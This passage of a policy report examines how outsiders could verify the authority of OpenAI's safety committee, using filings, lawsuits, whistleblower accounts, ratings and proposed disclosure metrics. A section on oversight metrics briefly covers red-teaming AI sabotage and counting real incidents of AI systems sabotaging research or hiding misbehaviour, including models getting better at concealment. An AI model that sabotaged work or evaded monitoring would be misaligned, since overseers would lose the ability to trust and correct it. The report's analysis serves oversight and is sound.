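The filing is less informative about how particular models are reviewed. Securities law is meant to protect investors, and Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic had little to say about the risks to everyone else. A dispute between a safety officer and the chief executive would normally appear in such a document only if it could affect the business.

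Once a company is listed, observers could learn from its filings that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. The company has to report such a resignation promptly and publish any letter the director writes about it. The rule covers only the listed company's own directors, so it would not apply to a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust or, if OpenAI's business were listed, to Kolter or Christiano.

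There is no comparable document for OpenAI yet. Because it expected the news to leak, the company announced in June that it had filed paperwork to go public (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). In September it ruled out listing its shares in 2026 (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*).

### Lawsuits and investigations

In a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman and OpenAI produced evidence of financial ties that OpenAI would have been unlikely to announce. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, the director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president all hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.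 D'Angelo was on the safety committee when OpenAI made it independent in 2024.

A director with such investments may still be a strict safety reviewer, but outsiders would want to know about them. Court records are an unreliable way to find out, because judges let each side demand only what is relevant to the dispute and often keep commercial secrets sealed. Musk's case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the committee's decisions on particular models were largely outside its scope.

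Regulators can demand documents without waiting for a trial. California's attorney general has investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and in October the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to produce documents about safety incidents and safeguards. These officials could ask for the committee's minutes, but the public would probably see them only if a case went to court or the officials published their findings.

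### What employees can tell outsiders

Whistleblowing is voluntary, but the law can make it safer. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

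An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. If Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not have protected him, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among its recipients.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups. They wrote that OpenAI had been working out its policies for the METR investigation as it went along, and that fear was now spreading among their former colleagues. They also wrote that Balesni had talked with board members and top executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning readable. This suggests some directors hear from technical staff directly, but the letter does not show whether the committee had ever acted on what it heard.

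An anonymous survey would reach staff who would never write such a letter. The European code of practice lists these surveys among the ways to tell whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns about serious risks, but companies don't have to publish the results. The closest public substitute at OpenAI may be a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 employees signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. The petition is evidence that many employees worried about the speed of development, but it doesn't show what the other employees thought, or whether anyone thought the committee could do something about it.

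### Ratings

Rating projects gather scattered evidence in one place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades companies. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, and gave none an overall grade above C+. The institute also sends the companies questionnaires, but answering them is voluntary.

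Such a grade can pressure companies to publish more, and a questionnaire can bring out facts that no law requires companies to disclose. But the graders cannot see minutes or interview staff without a company's consent. SaferAI's scores for written frameworks have the same limit. The *OpenAI Report Card* is more useful for its facts than for its grades, because it relies largely on press reports and other public documents and was written by people who had opposed the board structure they were grading.

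### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI still had its Preparedness team, a safety team that assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. The company reportedly called this streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

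OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

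The two accounts largely match in describing different leaders as responsible for different risks, but they differ on whether those leaders and their staff still amount to a Preparedness team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has the whole picture, but neither account shows how much time she has to maintain it or who combines the separate assessments.

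*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the same story in another outlet. An observer would have found two reports of a closure, but the second did not independently confirm the first.

The *OpenAI Report Card* dates the team's closure to just before the Hugging Face break-in, while the Financial Times dates it to weeks afterwards. The order matters because disruption from a reorganisation before the break-in could have contributed to the gap in monitoring, whereas a later reorganisation cannot have been a cause, though it might have made the repairs harder.

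Outsiders can follow up one clue in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the officials who may propose changes to it. If that post no longer exists, OpenAI should eventually correct the document, but it might not consider a job title important enough to include in the public list of changes.

A short, dated record would settle most of this without helping a competitor build a model. It would list who was responsible for each risk before and after July, how many staff work on it, and who now signs the combined assessment sent to the Safety Advisory Group.

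### Metrics that companies could report

Companies could also publish measurements of how well people supervise AI inside the company. As AI systems take over more research work, people may have more to check and less time to understand it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track this change.

They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both from the capacity for oversight, since a company may have capable reviewers but skip the review to save time or money. The table shows five of the metrics, with their estimates of how feasible each is and how sensitive the results would be.

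| Metric | What the company would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of sabotage attempts that its safeguards catch when it instructs an AI system to make them | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff's account of what AI contributed to decisions such as a training run or release, and who checked it | Low to moderate | High |
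| Researchers' time | How much of their time goes on reviewing AI output and other tasks, recorded by software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-written work with defects, according to how closely people had reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

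The retrospectives are the closest to re-reviewing approved proposals, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose a company later finds serious defects in 5 percent of the work that people reviewed closely and in 5 percent of the work they only glanced at. Close review may be useless, or it may be working well but applied to riskier work. The company could find out by choosing at random which pieces get a close review.

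Counts of subversion incidents are ambiguous too. A rise could mean that models are behaving worse or that monitoring has improved, and a fall could mean that models have become better at hiding subversion. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For instance, they would worry if AI became more involved in major decisions while defects in its work increased.

Staff surveys are among the easiest options. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic has already published results from one on whether Claude Opus 4.5 could replace a junior researcher. A survey on safety review would be no harder to run, though staff might answer it less freely.

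The metrics concern supervision of AI systems, so none of them directly measures whether managers listen to a safety committee. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey on high-stakes decisions into the existing process for approving them. The company could use that survey to measure whether managers listen by adding a question on whether any reviewer had objected and what changed as a result.

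One proposal is to report the more sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. These totals would help officials follow the general trend, but they cannot show whether the committee at any one company has real authority.

### Scoring OpenAI's committee

There is enough public information about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to attempt a scorecard. Each indicator is rated "shown" if there is public evidence that the committee itself did what a body with real authority would do, "contradicted" if there is evidence that it failed to, and "unknown" otherwise. A decision by OpenAI counts only if there is evidence linking it to the committee.

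| Indicator | Mark | What is public, and the source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or changes decisions | Unknown | OpenAI delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (company announcements). Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release (Associated Press interview, 2025). | Whether the committee objected, and when |
| Recorded dissent | Unknown | A new member has publicly criticised the industry's approach to risk (Christiano), and dismissed staff have written to the committee (Korbak and colleagues). | Votes, minutes and the committee's replies |
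| Remediation | Unknown | OpenAI added safeguards after the break-in and before releasing Astra (OpenAI). | Any finding by the committee, and what managers did about it |
| Review time | Unknown | OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the delay (company announcements). | When the committee received the evidence, and how long members spent on it |
| Access to raw information | Unknown | Managers brief the committee (OpenAI's July statement), and its chair may attend the company's board meetings (Associated Press interview, 2025). | Whether members can read original logs and question staff alone |

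No public evidence connects the committee to OpenAI's cancellation of a major product over safety concerns or to the monitoring gap that lasted until the break-in, so crediting or blaming it for either would be unsupported. A more generous assessor might still mark the first indicator as shown because the committee has the power to require such a cancellation, and a harsher one might mark remediation as contradicted because of the gap.

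The evidence on dissent comes closest to earning a better mark. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new member, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He would have been a poor choice for a company that wanted a docile committee. But he wrote this as he joined, so it is evidence that he thinks independently and doesn't show what happens when he objects to a decision.

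Five "unknown" scores don't show whether a committee has real authority, because a powerful committee that kept its work confidential would get the same scores as a ceremonial one. But this much secrecy is a choice. METR published the terms of its access to OpenAI's records, including what it could not see, and would get a much more informative score on the indicator for access to records. The US surveillance court publishes yearly counts of the applications it changes and refuses, even though its work is far more secret than reviewing a product launch.

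### The smallest useful disclosure

OpenAI could resolve most of the unknowns by publishing one page a year. It already intends to assess its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least every 12 months, and could publish the page at the same time. The entries below are invented.

| Subject | Example of a year's entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions | The committee considered six training or release decisions. Three went ahead unchanged, two changed and one stopped. In two of these last three cases, the committee had objected in writing before managers changed their plans. |
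| Dissent | Members recorded two written objections. Managers accepted one and gave written reasons for rejecting the other. No member resigned over a disagreement. |
| Findings | The committee had nine serious findings on its list. Managers repaired five, and someone independent tested three of the repairs. Two findings have been open for more than a year. |
| Time | The committee had between three and 20 working days from receiving the full file to the decision. Members and their own staff spent 610 hours on the six reviews. Two tests that they had asked for were unfinished when they decided. |
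| Access | The committee made 41 requests for records or interviews. It got 36 answers before the relevant decision and three afterwards, and managers refused two requests. Members may search records and interview staff without a manager present. |

From this example, an outsider could tell that the committee had probably changed two of the six decisions. It was also short of time at least once, and five of its 41 requests, about 12 percent, were not answered in time. The page would contain no model names, test results, security flaws or names of dissenters.

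Fewer entries would leave one of the five indicators unknown. More entries, especially a description of each case, would be useful but would give the company more reasons to refuse.

The page also needs two safeguards against a flattering account. Every member should sign it and be allowed to add a short statement that managers cannot edit. Someone from outside should compare a few randomly chosen entries with the original records.

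OpenAI may already be working with people suited to examining the committee's records. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The company has set protocols for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. It would need to let the assessors examine the committee's records too.

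Anthropic could publish a similar page for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not review models, so a more useful page for it would report whether the trustees had appointed or removed a director for safety reasons, and whether anyone had tried to change the trustees' powers.

### Likely objections from the companies

Companies will probably argue that members speak more frankly when their discussions are confidential. This is a good reason not to publish minutes, but a weaker reason not to publish the number of objections, because the managers most able to punish a dissenter usually already know who objected. Journalists might guess who it was because the committee is so small. Members could reduce this risk by reporting a single total that combines objections from the whole committee with those from individuals.

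Secrecy is a more serious concern for a company with only a few products. If OpenAI reported that one decision had been stopped, competitors might work out which model was involved. Publishing the page several months after the end of the year would make that information less useful to them. OpenAI also revealed much more than that when it explained why it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Publishing a rejected objection would make it easier for a plaintiff to start a lawsuit, using the objection as evidence that managers knew of a danger. But a court could usually order the company to produce the objection anyway, so withholding it mainly delays the problem. The greater risk is that publication would discourage members from writing objections down. The outside checker should therefore ask members in private whether they have raised concerns that the records leave out.

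The large audit firms objected to similar metrics, arguing that figures mislead without context, and AI companies could make the same argument. Three days might be enough for a minor update but far too few for a new frontier model. The company could add a sentence explaining any figure it thinks is misleading. Readers would still be better informed than they are now, when they have neither the figure nor the context.

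The work involved is a weaker reason not to keep a list of the committee's objections and requests. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards. Keeping the list would take far less work than producing that documentation.

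A company could also fear looking worse than rivals that publish nothing. The first to report two refused requests might get more criticism than a competitor whose committee never asks for anything. A common rule would solve this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports harmonised rules on transparency and accountability for frontier developers, as well as independent assessments. California could require the page by amending SB 53, for example. Until then, a company that wants credit for its committee has a reason to go first. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet verify his own committee's work.
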